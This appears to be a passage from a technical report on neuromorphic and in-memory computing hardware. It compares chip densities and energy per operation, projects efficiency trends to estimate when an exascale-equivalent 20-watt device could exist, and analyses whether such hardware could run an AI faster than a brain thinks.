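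A chip from IBM and the memory maker Micron suggests that conversion is a serious problem, at least for area. In *3D-NAND-CIM*, Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2026) used flash memory, which stores files in phones and is already manufactured in dozens of layers. They put the converters and control circuits on a separate chip and joined it face to face with the memory through tiny copper pads. The memory holds 24 million weights in about 0.25 square millimetres, but the circuits needed to use it take up about 5 square millimetres, 20 times as much.

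Even so, the chip fits 4.8 million weights per square millimetre, more than four times as many as Loihi 2 and about 170 times as many as the phase-change chip. At that density, 10^14 weights would take up about 21 square metres, of which the flash itself would account for only about 1 square metre. Narayanan and colleagues expect to shrink the other circuits considerably, because their prototype includes calibration features and extra memory that a product wouldn't need.

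The chip uses only one of the 48 layers in each grid at a time. Each calculation takes 360 billionths of a second, so working through every weight takes about 17 millionths of a second. This limits the chip's speed, but a brain synapse receives a spike only about once every 1.4 seconds, so a brain-scale machine could work with much longer delays. Such a machine needs something close to this design, with dense storage and little arithmetic per weight.

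The chip's energy use is less impressive. At its most efficient, it achieves 4.2 TOPS/W, or about 240 femtojoules per operation. That is more than twice the energy per operation implied by NVIDIA's rating for 8-bit arithmetic on a Rubin GPU. NVIDIA's rating is a theoretical peak, however, and a grid never has to fetch its weights. The flash chip's results are about as precise as if it had stored each weight in 3 bits. With a network of 11 million weights, it identified 95.96% of images correctly on a test with ten categories, compared with 96.39% for software. On a harder test with a hundred categories, the gap grew to more than three percentage points.

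Narayanan and colleagues also compare their chip with earlier ones. A 2025 memristor chip reached 20.7 TOPS/W, the highest figure among the designs that keep their weights without power, but it holds only 64,000 weights and ran a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The largest chip in their comparison, from 2022, holds 76 million weights in a different type of flash memory and reached 5.2 TOPS/W.

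### Weights that have to change

All these chips work best with fixed weights. Rewriting a memristor takes more energy than reading it and gradually wears it out. Kudithipudi and colleagues want a new memory that uses about a femtojoule to write a bit, works below 1 volt and survives more than 10^17 writes.

Katti and colleagues favour the ferroelectric diode, which co-author Jariwala has helped develop. A voltage changes the direction of electric polarization inside a thin film, which changes how easily current passes. The device also conducts much better in one direction than the other. In a large grid of ordinary memristors, current can leak along unintended paths through neighbouring devices, so designers usually add a transistor to each one. The ferroelectric diode blocks these leaks without an added transistor, which saves space.

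According to Katti and colleagues, these diodes store 3 to 5 bits, use less than 50 femtojoules to write each bit and survive over a billion writes, but need at least 3 volts. A billion writes is far below 10^17, though it might be enough for a synapse. If a weight changed ten times a second, the device would reach a billion writes in about three years. The largest array they report is 128 by 128, or 16,384 devices. They estimate that a commercial process could fit 100 megabytes into a similar area, but nobody appears to have built one.

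Ulmann and colleagues describe a way to train analogue grids without backpropagation, so no error signal has to travel back through the network. The circuit settles once with its outputs free, then again while a weak signal pushes the outputs towards the right answer. Each weight changes according to the difference between the squared voltages across its device in the two states. These measurements already include the effects of each chip's faults, so the method allows for them. Training still requires rewriting the devices often, so better endurance would matter as much as a better learning rule.

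### Artificial neurons from one memristor

Some researchers are replacing the neuron instead of the synapse. A team led by Joshua Yang at the University of Southern California built an artificial neuron from a memristor, a transistor and a resistor. *Ion-Based Memristive Devices Unlock Compact and Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Computing*, the team's own account of the 2025 work, explains that silver or copper in an insulating layer forms a thread under a voltage. Repeated pulses lengthen the thread, much as a neuron adds up its inputs. Between pulses the thread dissolves, much as a neuron's charge leaks away. When the thread bridges the layer, the current jumps and the artificial neuron fires. The circuit also pauses after firing, becomes easier to trigger after recent activity, and behaves partly at random, as real neurons do.

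USC Viterbi's *Artificial neurons developed by USC team replicate biological function* describes a device that physically reproduces a neuron's behaviour, while digital chips only calculate it. In *Constructing artificial neurons with functional parameters comprehensively matching biological values*, Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025) report artificial neurons whose signals match biological ones in strength, energy and timing. They connected one to a living cell and used it to interpret the cell's state, which could be useful for medical implants.

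Neither result does much to shrink a brain-scale machine. Synapses take up most of the space, and each memristor device implements only one neuron, while a digital core simulates thousands in turn. Both results also concern individual neurons, and a large machine would need billions that behave alike.

### Many chips on one wafer

Packing existing chips more tightly is closer to practical use. Chips in separate packages normally communicate through a circuit board, with long wires and relatively few connections. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) write in *DarwinWafer* that this makes data rates, delays and energy use several orders of magnitude worse than within a chip. Sending a 32-bit spike packet between packages would use 32,000 to 320,000 femtojoules, based on figures from Ho and colleagues. This overhead is small if the spike reaches hundreds of synapses on the other chip, but large if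 it reaches only a few.

The Zhejiang University team mounted 64 unpackaged Darwin3 chips on a 300-millimetre silicon disc that connects them with fine wires. The disc bends during assembly because silicon and the packaging materials expand by different amounts when heated. To keep the connections intact, the engineers pressed the disc onto spring-loaded pins, which also lets them remove it for repairs.

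DarwinWafer has 150 million neurons and 6.4 billion synapses, and draws about 100 watts. Zhu and colleagues measured an average of 4,900 femtojoules per synaptic operation, which by Olin-Ammentorp's figures is roughly 16 to 160 times as much as a brain uses. Zhu and colleagues also report a peak speed of 64 trillion synaptic operations a second. At 100 watts, that would mean about 1,600 femtojoules per operation, so the two figures must apply to different conditions. Intel's Hala Point uses about 6,800 femtojoules per operation at its maximum power and speed. DarwinWafer therefore uses somewhat less energy per operation despite its older 22-nanometre transistors, although the operations on the two machines may not be equivalent.

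It is unclear how much of this comes from the packaging. Each server in the Darwin Monkey machine also contains 64 of these chips and typically draws about 133 watts. If those chips are in ordinary packages, the wafer has cut power by at most a quarter, and other equipment in the server probably accounts for some of that difference.

The team has used the wafer for models of animal brains. One chip held two models of a zebrafish brain, each with 70,000 neurons, and 32 chips held a mouse model with 9.5 million neurons and 500 million synapses. The mouse model used about a sixth of the synapses available on those chips. Zhu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.645 between its connections and the biological ones. This measures how faithfully they copied the wiring, but gives little indication of whether the model behaves like a mouse's brain.

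Matching the human brain's 10^14 synapses would take nearly 16,000 DarwinWafers, together drawing 1.6 megawatts. Better packaging speeds up communication but doesn't shrink the synapses.

### Stacking, and the heat it traps

Stacking chips saves floor space and shortens wires, because a signal can go straight up instead of across. Katti and colleagues estimate that doubling a machine's neurons multiplies its energy use by about eight when memory and processor are far apart. Placing memory beside the processor lowers that factor to four, and stacking the memory could lower it to 2.8.

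They require spikes to be sparse enough to limit heat. A stack of ten equally active layers produces ten times as much heat as one layer but has only the same top surface area to release it. Heat from the inner layers also has to pass through the outer ones, so the temperature difference inside the stack grows roughly with the square of its height.

Neuromorphic chips have an advantage in stacking because they produce little heat. DarwinWafer produces about 0.14 watts per square centimetre, averaged over the whole disc, and its chips stayed between 34 and 36 °C. NVIDIA's H100 GPU produces about 86 watts per square centimetre. In theory, a stack of about 600 DarwinWafers would produce as much heat per square centimetre as one H100, although the middle of the stack would be much harder to cool than a flat chip.

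The flash chip from IBM and Micron largely avoids the problem because it stacks only memory, and just one layer in each grid carries current at a time. The circuits that produce most of the heat sit in a single layer. Stacking processors as well is still a research aim. The ideal for Katti and colleagues is a chip that combines processors, memory and in-memory computing in one stack.

### Superconductors and light

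Superconducting circuits use Josephson junctions, which are two superconductors separated by a thin barrier. A junction can emit a spike-like pulse that lasts a few trillionths of a second and uses around 10^-19 joules. The circuits usually have to stay at about 4 degrees above absolute zero. Even a perfect refrigerator would need 74 watts to remove each watt of heat at that temperature, and real ones need several hundred. A junction might still use less energy than a transistor after accounting for cooling, so the approach could make sense in a data centre. In a machine limited to 20 watts, the cold circuits could use only a few hundredths of a watt, and the refrigerator alone would be much bigger than a brain. The wire loops that hold the pulses are also typically micrometres across, far larger than a transistor.

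Optical circuits can multiply by weakening or combining beams of light, and many colours can share one path. They can be very fast, but their parts are bulky. If each optical synapse were 10 micrometres square, 10^14 of them would cover 10,000 square metres. A designer could store the weights electronically and send them to a smaller optical circuit when needed, but moving them would use energy that storing them in place avoids. Light is more promising for links between chips or wafers.

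### Living neurons

The Australian company Cortical Labs grows human neurons from stem cells on a chip whose electrodes stimulate them and record their responses. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) describes a rack in Singapore with 20 of the company's units. The rack contains about 16 million neurons and draws 800 to 1,000 watts, including the power for the equipment that keeps the cells alive. That many neurons in a human brain use about 0.004 watts, so the rack uses over 200,000 times as much power per neuron.

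The cells last about six months, and whatever they have learned is presumably lost when they die. Nobody has published a benchmark, so we can't say how much computing the rack does. Ulmann and colleagues expect biological computers to be useful mainly where living cells already have a role, such as sensing chemicals or controlling a therapy.

### Ranking by working systems

The table ranks the remedies by the number of synapses or weights in their largest demonstrated systems. The last column gives the number of copies of each system needed to reach 10^14 synapses.

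| Remedy | System | Synapses or weights | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips joined on a wafer | DarwinWafer (Zhu and colleagues) | 6.4 billion | 16,000 |
| Flash memory in one layer | 2022 chip (in Narayanan and colleagues' comparison) | 76 million | 1.3 million |
| Flash memory in a stack | IBM and Micron's chip (Narayanan and colleagues) | 24 million | 4 million |
| Phase-change memory | 2023 chip (in the same comparison) | 8.5 million | 12 million |
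| Ferroelectric diodes | 128 by 128 array (Katti and colleagues) | 16,384 | 6 billion |

No superconducting or optical system seems to come close to the top of this list. The Singapore rack has more neurons than many neuromorphic chips, but it can't be ranked without a synapse count or a benchmark. Ranking by single-device figures would give a very different order. The ferroelectric diode would be near the top because of its low write energy, and DarwinWafer would barely appear because it uses ordinary transistors and no new kind of memory.

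The stacked flash chip probably has the best chance of scaling up. Its working circuitry covers only about 5 square millimetres, and it uses a type of memory that factories already mass-produce. Its makers still have to show that many such chips can work together and that networks much larger than 11 million weights can tolerate the chips' errors.

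## When could an exascale-equivalent neuromorphic system fit in a small device?

If computers keep getting more efficient at their long-run historical pace, a machine doing 10^18 8-bit operations a second could run on the brain's 20 watts by about 2045. At a slower pace, closer to that of recent AI chips, it would take until about 2056. Both dates count operations that a sparse network skips toward the total, and both assume that the trend lasts for decades. Ordinary transistors may reach their limits first, and memory also has to shrink. Engineers have missed similar targets by a wide margin before.

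### What DARPA asked for in 2008

In 2008, DARPA invited proposals for SyNAPSE, the programme that produced TrueNorth. *SyNAPSE* (Modha, 2008) reproduces the programme's description, which claimed that programmable computers were a million to a billion times less efficient than biological systems in complex real-world environments. The programme's vision was neuromorphic technology "scalable to biological levels". Modha, who led IBM's work, later gave the ultimate target as 10^10 neurons and 10^14 synapses. That is about a ninth as many neurons as the human brain has, but as many synapses by the low estimate. He thought the synapse target probably came from two neuroscience textbooks, which put the human total at 0.6 x 10^14 and 2.4 x 10^14.

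Secondary accounts often add that the machine was meant to use one kilowatt and occupy two litres. Modha mentions neither limit, so both are best treated as unconfirmed.

The first SyNAPSE contracts went to HRL Laboratories, Hewlett-Packard and IBM, according to History of Information's *The SyNAPSE Neuromorphic Machine Technology Project Begins*. Six years later, DARPA's *SyNAPSE Program Develops Advanced Brain-Inspired Chip* (2014) presented TrueNorth, which used about a hundredth of the energy of the best conventional systems on pattern-recognition tests. The gap DARPA had described was at least a millionfold. The machine Livermore bought in 2016 had 1/24,000 of the target number of synapses.

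The 390,000 TrueNorth chips needed for 10^14 synapses would draw 25 kilowatts, and their silicon would cover 168 square metres. Even if engineers thinned the silicon to a tenth of a millimetre and stacked it without gaps, it would fill 17 litres. Meeting the neuron target would take only 10,000 chips and 650 watts.

IBM reached 10^14 synapses in software, in the slow simulation on the Sequoia supercomputer. According to Modha's figures, the team's simulations used 1 terabyte of memory in February 2007 and 1.5 petabytes in October 2012, doubling about every six months. The team achieved this by moving to bigger computers. A simulation can grow as fast as funding allows, but fitting that many synapses in a small device requires less hardware for each one.

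Later neuromorphic machines haven't improved on the synapses per watt of Livermore's 2016 TrueNorth machine. It had about 1.6 billion, while Hala Point and Darwin Monkey each have about 50 million. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Hala Point, because 2,600 watts is its maximum power and its neurons are far more flexible than TrueNorth's. But Livermore's machine is still the closest of the three to the 100 billion synapses per watt needed to run 10^14 synapses on one kilowatt.

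### Predictions and how much they are worth

The most prominent recent timetable is Lip-Bu Tan's plan for Intel to spend 10 to 15 years on a new architecture modelled on the brain. According to Peddie, Tan uses the brain's 20 watts as his benchmark and says today's AI racks draw thousands of times more. That is about right, since a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs needs roughly 180 kilowatts, or 9,000 times as much as the brain.

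Tan had made similar remarks in September 2026. 鲍 reports in *英特尔CEO：CPU仅满足五成需求，14A明年一季度投产，新架构或将推理功耗降至GPU的1/15* that Tan described a ten-year project, with neuromorphic chips as one of its main bets, and saw room to cut the power used for computing by a factor of 10,000. That is 13.3 doublings of efficiency. Intel would have to double efficiency every nine months to get there in 10 years, or about every 13 or 14 months to get there in 15, while the historical average is about 19 months. But Tan didn't promise the whole gain by the end of the project, and he seems to have derived the factor from the brain's power use, not from a chip design.

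Neuromorphic computing is one of seven areas in a roadmap that Intel's chief technology officer, Pushkar Ranade, outlined in November, alongside quantum computing, silicon photonics and new materials (Liang, 2026, *Intel targets silicon photonics, in-memory computing beyond GPUs*). *Intel quiere el ‘santo grial’ de la computación* (El Financiero, 2026) describes what may be the company's most concrete brain-related project, a partnership with Echo Neural Technologies, founded by the neurosurgeon Eddie Chang. The partners want to train algorithms directly on recordings of human brain activity, with the goal of continuous speech processing. This could make software more efficient, but it isn't a plan for a small exascale machine.

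In IT之家's *前英特尔 CEO 基辛格：随着 AI 需要“一万倍的效率飞跃”，渐进式芯片性能提升无法满足* (2026), Pat Gelsinger, Tan's predecessor, also says that AI needs a 10,000-fold gain. He gives no date for achieving it, and says progress depends on breakthroughs in optics, power delivery, cooling, materials and packaging. He now works for a venture capital firm that funds companies in some of these areas.

Researchers in the field have been more cautious. The 2025 roadmap by Kudithipudi and colleagues had 24 contributors, including staff from Intel Labs and one of the founders of SpiNNaker. According to Flaherty's *Review looks at roadmap for neuromorphic computing at scale*, it identifies features that need improvement, such as sparsity, and forecasts a range of hardware for different uses. It doesn't seem to set a date for a brain-scale machine. Kudithipudi did compare the field's position to an "AlexNet-like moment", referring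 to the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012.

Futurists are more willing to name a year. In the thread *Neuromorphic Computing news and discussions*, wjfox, the administrator of the Future Timeline forum, wrote in 2023 that DeepSouth or a rival would reach brain scale at roughly the time the site had predicted, 2025. The largest neuromorphic machine of 2025 had about a thousandth of a brain's synapses. Wjfox later asked when an exaflop would run on 20 watts. Another member guessed that home computers could take 20 years to go from 10^14 operations a second to 10^18. That is a doubling every 18 months, close to the historical rate for efficiency, but the guess is about home computers and sets no limit on power consumption.

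| Source and date | Claim | Basis | Weight it deserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, 2008 (Modha) | 10^10 neurons and 10^14 synapses | funded engineering target | high when set, but the hardware fell far short |
| Future Timeline, 2023 (wjfox) | brain scale around 2025 | growth curve and one planned machine | low, and the date has passed |
| Future Timeline member, 2025 (wjfox) | about 20 years from 10^14 to 10^18 at home | guess | low |
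| Roadmap, 2025 (Flaherty) | no date apparent | review by 24 specialists | high on obstacles, none on timing |
| Tan, September 2026 (鲍) | room for a 10,000-fold cut in power | comparison with the brain | low to moderate |
| Tan, December 2026 (Peddie) | 10 to 15 years of work | chief executive's intention | moderate as a plan, low as a forecast |

None of these sources shows the reasoning that leads from today's chips to its predicted date. An estimate based on measured efficiency is also rough, but readers can check it and change the assumptions.

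### Koomey's law

Koomey's law is the observation that computations per joule have doubled at a regular rate, which Katti and colleagues put at once every 1.57 years. They say a useful operation took about 100 joules in the 1940s, the era of the early electronic computer ENIAC, and takes around a trillionth of a joule on accelerators such as NVIDIA's P100. That 10^14-fold improvement equals 46.5 doublings, which would take 73 years at that rate, close to the actual interval.

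If the trend continues, the time needed to reach a target is

years = T × log₂(target efficiency / present efficiency)

where T is the doubling time and log₂ gives the number of doublings. A machine doing 10^18 operations a second on 20 watts needs an efficiency of 50,000 TOPS/W. Intel rates Hala Point at 15 TOPS/W, so efficiency has to rise by a factor of 3,300. That takes 11.7 doublings, or 18 years at the historical rate and 29 years if each doubling takes 2.5 years.

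The table repeats the calculation for other starting points and for a target of 10^15 operations a second, which is Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. All the targets are for a system that uses 20 watts.

| Starting point | TOPS/W now | Years to 10^18, at 1.57 per doubling | Years to 10^18, at 2.5 | Years to 10^15, at 1.57 | Years to 10^15, at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point, 8-bit, counting skipped operations | 15 | 18 | 29 | 3 | 4 |
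| Vera Rubin data centre, 8-bit | 7 | 20 | 32 | 4 | 7 |
| Hala Point, 8-bit, only operations performed | 0.15 | 29 | 46 | 13 | 21 |
| El Capitan, 64-bit | 0.061 | 31 | 49 | 15 | 24 |

Changing the target or the starting point by a factor of ten moves the date by 3.3 doublings, which is five years at the faster rate and eight at the slower one. The definition of brain-level computing therefore affects the date more than the choice between Hala Point and a GPU. By Intel's count, neuromorphic chips are already efficient enough to reach the bottom of Carlsmith's range, 10^13, on 20 watts. Reaching the top, 10^17, on the same power would take another 13 to 21 years.

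### How fast is efficiency improving now?

The energy efficiency of supercomputers at 64-bit arithmetic is improving much more slowly than it used to. Frontier, which topped the TOP500 list in 2022, does about 50 billion operations a second per watt by Madhavan's round figures. KAIROS, the most efficient machine in June 2026, does about 73 billion. At that pace, efficiency doubles only every seven years, and supercomputers would need about 140 years to reach 10^18 64-bit operations a second on 20 watts.

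AI chips have done better. Katti and colleagues list NVIDIA's H100, a GPU from 2022, at 5.65 TOPS/W for 8-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA's rating counts operations on zeros that the chip can skip, and without them the figure is about 2.8 TOPS/W. A Rubin GPU from 2026 reaches about 9.7 TOPS/W, counting only the GPU's own power. Efficiency has risen 3.4-fold in four years, doubling every 2.2 or 2.3 years. At that rate, the first row of the table gives 26 years, or about 2053. Because this compares only two chips, using the manufacturer's peak ratings, it supports a doubling time of two to three years better than any exact figure.

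A comparison over a longer period gives a similar answer. Mead's 1990 paper implies that digital chips then used about 10^-7 joules per operation. KAIROS uses 1.36 x 10^-11 joules, so efficiency doubled 12.8 times in 36 years, or once every 2.8 years. The true rate for chips was probably somewhat faster, because the KAIROS figure covers a whole machine.

Efficiency used to improve faster because shrinking a transistor lowered both its capacitance and its operating voltage. By the ½CV² formula, halving both cuts the energy lost in each switch to an eighth. But transistors leak too much current if the voltage falls far below today's levels, and halving the capacitance alone only halves the energy. Katti and colleagues describe other signs of the slowdown. Clock speeds rose from a few megahertz to 3 or 4 gigahertz by the early 2000s and have barely changed since. The speed of a single processor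 core rose nearly 1,000-fold between the late 1980s and 2010 and then levelled off. Chipmakers still add transistors at close to the old pace but now use them to do more things at once.

Neuromorphic chips also don't get regular new generations. Loihi 2 dates from 2021. If Intel had kept to the historical trend, its neuromorphic chips would now be about nine times as efficient as Loihi 2, at more than 130 TOPS/W. GPU makers can finance a new generation every year or two because they sell so many chips. A neuromorphic chip that sells mainly to research laboratories may fall behind the trend even if its design is better.

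### What could end the trend early, or beat it

Ordinary transistors could get about halfway to the target, measured in doublings of energy efficiency. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies a rough limit of 0.9 femtojoules per 8-bit operation. At that limit, 10^18 operations a second would take 900 watts, 45 times the brain's power. A Rubin GPU is 6.8 doublings away from the limit, so conventional chips would reach it in 11 to 17 years and then stop improving.

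A machine might still be exascale-equivalent on 20 watts if it skipped most operations. At 0.9 femtojoules per operation, 20 watts would power about 2.2 x 10^16 operations a second. The machine would therefore have to match a dense network that does 10^18 operations a second while skipping about 98 of every 100. Intel's test of Hala Point skipped 99 of every 100, but its input was random noise. The most important open question for the 20-watt target is probably whether a capable AI model could skip as many without losing ability, which can't be determined from trends in transistors.

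Better designs could also produce sudden gains. Tan says that chips from SambaNova and Cerebras, two companies Intel supports, match GPUs at certain tasks on a tenth to a fifteenth of the power. If that held generally, the gain would equal three or four doublings, or five to ten years of progress. Neither company's chips imitate neurons. According to Katti and colleagues, a 2025 work by Izhikevich claims that spiking versions of language models based on look-up tables could use 10,000 times less computation. If this held for large models, it would close the gap almost at once, but Katti and colleagues mention it only briefly and give no test at that scale.

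Engineers also don't know what they need to copy. GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tracks emerging science, points out that current models of neurons and learning leave out details known to be important in the brain, and that nobody knows which of them a machine needs. A machine might need more than 10^18 simple operations if the missing details are important, or fewer than 10^15 if most of the biology is irrelevant.

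### Memory has to shrink too

Koomey's law concerns arithmetic, but a brain-scale machine also needs memory for its weights. At 4 bits each, 10^14 weights need 50 terabytes. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, and Katti and colleagues say that the memory in AI hardware doubles about every two years. The H100 had 80 gigabytes, so NVIDIA has roughly kept to that rate. At that rate, one GPU could store a weight for every synapse in a brain in about 15 years, or 22 if the brain has 10^15 synapses.

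The machine must read the weights as well as store them. If each of 10^14 synapses receives 0.7 spikes a second, and each spike requires reading a 4-bit weight, the machine reads 2.8 x 10^14 bits a second. At about 5,000 femtojoules per bit from external memory, this takes 1,400 watts, not counting arithmetic. A desktop computer with a good power supply could just about provide that much power, but a 20-watt device would need to cut the power used for reading at least 70-fold. In practice, the weights would have to sit inside or beside the circuits that use them.

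Storing 10^14 weights would take 90 square metres of silicon with Loihi 2's memory, or 21 square metres with the stacked flash chip from IBM and Micron. To fit in a hand-held device with room for 10 square centimetres of chips, the flash design would have to become 21,000 times denser, which would take 29 years if density doubled every two years. If its makers shrank the surrounding circuits until the flash itself determined the chip's area, the remaining 1,000-fold increase would take 20 years at the same rate.

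The outlook is worse for SRAM. Loihi 2 came four years after the first Loihi but has only 1.8 times as many synapses per square millimetre, which is a doubling every 4.7 years. Katti and colleagues warn that SRAM, DRAM and flash all face severe limits below about 10 nanometres. Flash makers have avoided some of these limits by adding layers, which is a good reason to expect a small brain-scale device to use something like flash.

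A useful AI system might need much less memory than a brain, and some phones already have enough storage for a trillion 4-bit weights. But reading all of them once from external memory would use about 20 joules, which is all the energy a 5-watt device uses in four seconds. A model that had to do this for every token would be far too slow for conversation.

### A rack, a desktop box and a hand-held device

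The power budgets below are assumptions about what each kind of device can supply and cool. The dates are projected from Hala Point's 15 TOPS/W at the end of 2026, with efficiency doubling every 1.57 or 2.5 years, and cover arithmetic only.

| Device | Power | Femtojoules allowed per operation | Date for 10^18 operations a second | Date for 10^15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rack | 100 kW | 100 | efficient enough now | efficient enough now |
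| Desktop box | 1 kW | 1 | 2036 to 2042 | efficient enough now |
| Brain-like box | 20 W | 0.02 | 2045 to 2056 | 2029 to 2031 |
| Hand-held device | 5 W | 0.005 | 2048 to 2061 | 2032 to 2036 |

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack is already exascale in 8-bit arithmetic, but it needs more than 100 kilowatts. A neuromorphic equivalent would take about 50 Hala Points, which fill seven racks. Fitting them into one rack would require chips about seven times as dense, which is two or three generations of improvement, so a neuromorphic exascale rack is possible in the early 2030s if someone decides to build it. Katti and colleagues doubt that neuromorphic chips will join GPUs in data-centre racks soon, because they lack the necessary software and can't yet handle large batches. A rack that also held 10^14 synapses would take longer, because Hala Point's chips would need 112 racks to hold that many, even at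 their maximum synapse count. Fitting that many synapses into one rack would take about 14 years if density doubled every two years.

A reasonable estimate for a desktop box is the late 2030s to the mid-2040s. The arithmetic and memory it needs would become possible at about the same time. However, 1 femtojoule per operation is just above the estimated limit for ordinary transistors, and progress would probably slow as chips neared that limit, so the later dates are more likely. Tan's schedule of 10 to 15 years would end between 2036 and 2041, which is more plausible for a desktop machine than for one that runs on 20 watts.

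A hand-held exascale device is unlikely before 2050 and may never be possible with ordinary transistors. It would have to use about 0.005 femtojoules per operation, roughly 180 times less than the estimated limit for ordinary transistors, or skip more than 99% of its operations. It would also need memory thousands of times denser than that of the best neuromorphic prototypes. Physics allows the lower energy use, since 0.005 femtojoules is still well over 1,000 times the Landauer limit for one bit. A hand-held device doing 10^15 operations a second is much easier to build and could arrive in the 2030s, though probably with enough memory for a large language model's weights but not for a brain's synapses.

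## Would neuromorphic hardware run an AI faster than a brain thinks?

Some small neuromorphic chips run their neurons at least 1,000 times as fast as biological ones, but nobody has run a capable AI on one at that speed. Language models on conventional chips already write faster than people speak. Neuromorphic hardware would help most with running a single very large network quickly, which GPUs do badly.

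### Delay, sequence and throughput

An AI's speed can mean three things. Delay is the time between a question and the start of the answer. Sequential speed is the number of steps per second in one chain of thought, where each step needs the result of the one before. Throughput is the total work a machine does each second for all its users.

Suppose a model produces 100 tokens a second. A problem that needs a million tokens of sequential reasoning would take the model 2.8 hours. A thousand copies would together produce 100,000 tokens a second, but none would finish that chain of reasoning any sooner.

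Most projects contain some work that several copies can share. Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing, gives the overall gain:

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

Here s is the share of the original time that can't be shortened, and N is the speedup of the rest. If a tenth of a project's reasoning has to happen in sequence, 1,000 copies finish the project only 9.9 times as fast as one copy. A single copy that thinks 1,000 times as fast finishes it 1,000 times as fast, if it never has to wait for anything else.

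### Why GPUs serve crowds better than individuals

Batching saves energy because many users share each reading of a model's weights, but it slows down each user's replies. The time per token is roughly L + a × b, where L is the time to read the weights, b is the number of users in the batch, and a is the extra time for each user. With L at 10 milliseconds and a at 0.1, the results are:

| Users in the batch | Time per token | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second |
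|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 ms | 99 | 99 |
| 100 | 20 ms | 50 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 110 ms | 9 | 9,100 |

Serving 100 users at once instead of one halves each user's speed but multiplies total output by 50, so a company that sells tokens has a strong reason to fill its batches. Batching also adds delay, and Intel gives camera video as an example of data affected by it. If a camera takes 30 frames a second and the GPU waits for eight, the first frame is delayed by almost a quarter of a second.

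GPU programmers can use some spare arithmetic capacity to generate a single sequence faster. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. If three tokens are kept per pass on average, each reading of the weights produces three tokens instead of one. The gain is limited because the small model's guesses become less accurate further ahead.

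Putting memory beside each neuron removes most of the wait for data. A Rubin GPU can read roughly 20 terabytes a second from its fast memory, enough to cover all of it about 70 times a second. Hala Point has only about 18 gigabytes of synapse memory, but according to Intel its total memory bandwidth is 16 petabytes a second, enough to read all 18 gigabytes almost 900,000 times a second. Its arithmetic is slower than its memory, but at 380 trillion synaptic operations a second, it could still use each of 18 billion 8-bit weights about 21,000 times a second, 300 times as often as the GPU can read through its fast memory.

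### How fast neuromorphic machines run

The analogue BrainScaleS machines are the fastest neuromorphic systems relative to biology. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) describes an installation of 20 wafer modules that ran its neurons 10,000 times as fast as biological ones. *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019) gives a speed-up of 1,000 to 10,000 times for the first generation of these machines. At 10,000 times, one second on the machine covers 2.8 hours of biological time.

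BrainScaleS-2 runs 1,000 times as fast as biology, and a single chip has 512 neurons and 131,072 synapses, according to *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022). The circuits are fast because they have tiny capacitors and comparatively large currents. A leak that takes 10 milliseconds in a cell takes 10 microseconds on the chip.

| System | Neurons | Speed (biological real time = 1) |
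|---|---|---|
| BrainScaleS-1 | up to 512 per chip, many chips per wafer | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| BrainScaleS-2 | 512 | 1,000 |
| Hala Point, part full | fewer than 1.15 billion | up to 200 |
| Four Graphcore IPUs (Schöfmann and colleagues) | 77,000 | 22.7 |
| Hala Point, full | 1.15 billion | 20 |
| TrueNorth | 1 million | 1 |
| 14,012 GPUs (Lu and colleagues) | 86 billion | 0.008 to 0.015 |

Hala Point probably has two speeds because each core divides its time among its neurons. When the machine is full, each core updates about 8,200 neurons in turn. If a step represents one millisecond of biological time, running at 20 times real time means 20,000 steps a second, or about 6 billionths of a second for each neuron. With a tenth as many neurons, the core can update each one ten times as often, which gives the factor of 200. Intel doesn't say which network or test either figure comes from, so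 both are best read as the machine's capacity.

Each analogue neuron has its own circuit, so adding neurons needn't slow the others down. But the spikes still have to travel between neurons, and a network running 1,000 times as fast sends 1,000 times as many each second.

Mihai Petrovici of the University of Bern, who has worked on BrainScaleS-2, is one of those who argue for acceleration. In The Transmitter's *How neuromorphic computing could improve AI* (2026), a podcast interview from September, he explains how neuromorphic computing can speed up AI and brain simulations and reduce their energy use. The notes to the interview, Theoretical Neuroscience Podcast's *On neuromorphic computing*, contrast AI chips, which often do arithmetic on simplified neurons at gigahertz rates, with brains, whose neurons have much richer internal behaviour but exchange spikes over milliseconds. Accelerated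 chips are designed to combine brain-like neurons with speeds closer to those of electronics.

The benefit is clearest for research that needs long or repeated runs. *Versatile emulation of spiking neural networks on an accelerated neuromorphic substrate* (Billaudelle, Stradmann et al., 2019) lists two uses: emulating long experiments and running many trials in quick succession. A network that needs a biological day to learn something would take 86 seconds at 1,000 times real time. These speeds can't be assumed for AI, because the chips that have shown them hold far too few synapses for a language model.

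### One fast mind or a thousand copies?

Jacob Cannell has argued that GPUs can't run a brain-sized network much faster than a brain. In his account, a GPU does about as much arithmetic as a brain but has about 1,000 times less memory and memory bandwidth. One brain-sized network therefore needs about 1,000 GPUs just to hold its weights. Those GPUs can do the arithmetic for about 1,000 brains, so they can run 1,000 copies of the same mind, each at roughly the speed of a brain. A million GPUs could run a million copies, or 1,000 copies each of 1,000 different minds, but none of them would think faster.

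He thought GPUs could not speed up one such network a thousandfold in the near future, but that more advanced neuromorphic hardware probably could. He uses "neuromorphic" broadly, often including any chip that combines memory with processing.

Newer hardware gives a similar result. Storing a brain's synapses takes at least 205 Rubin GPUs. If the GPUs read all their weights 70 times a second, a dense network of that size runs at 70 steps a second, compared with the roughly 100 that Cannell assumes for a brain. Running one copy of the network uses about 1/500 of the GPUs' rated 4-bit arithmetic, so the same cluster could run up to 500 copies at once if it had room for each copy's separate memories.

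To take 100,000 steps a second, the owner could spread the weights over about 1,400 times as many GPUs, or nearly 300,000. Each GPU would then have so few weights to read that memory would no longer be the bottleneck. But they would all have to exchange results within 10 microseconds at every step, and communication already made the cortical model slower on eight IPUs than on four. Cannell's conclusion therefore looks right for dense networks of this size, although the main obstacle at such speeds is communication rather than memory.

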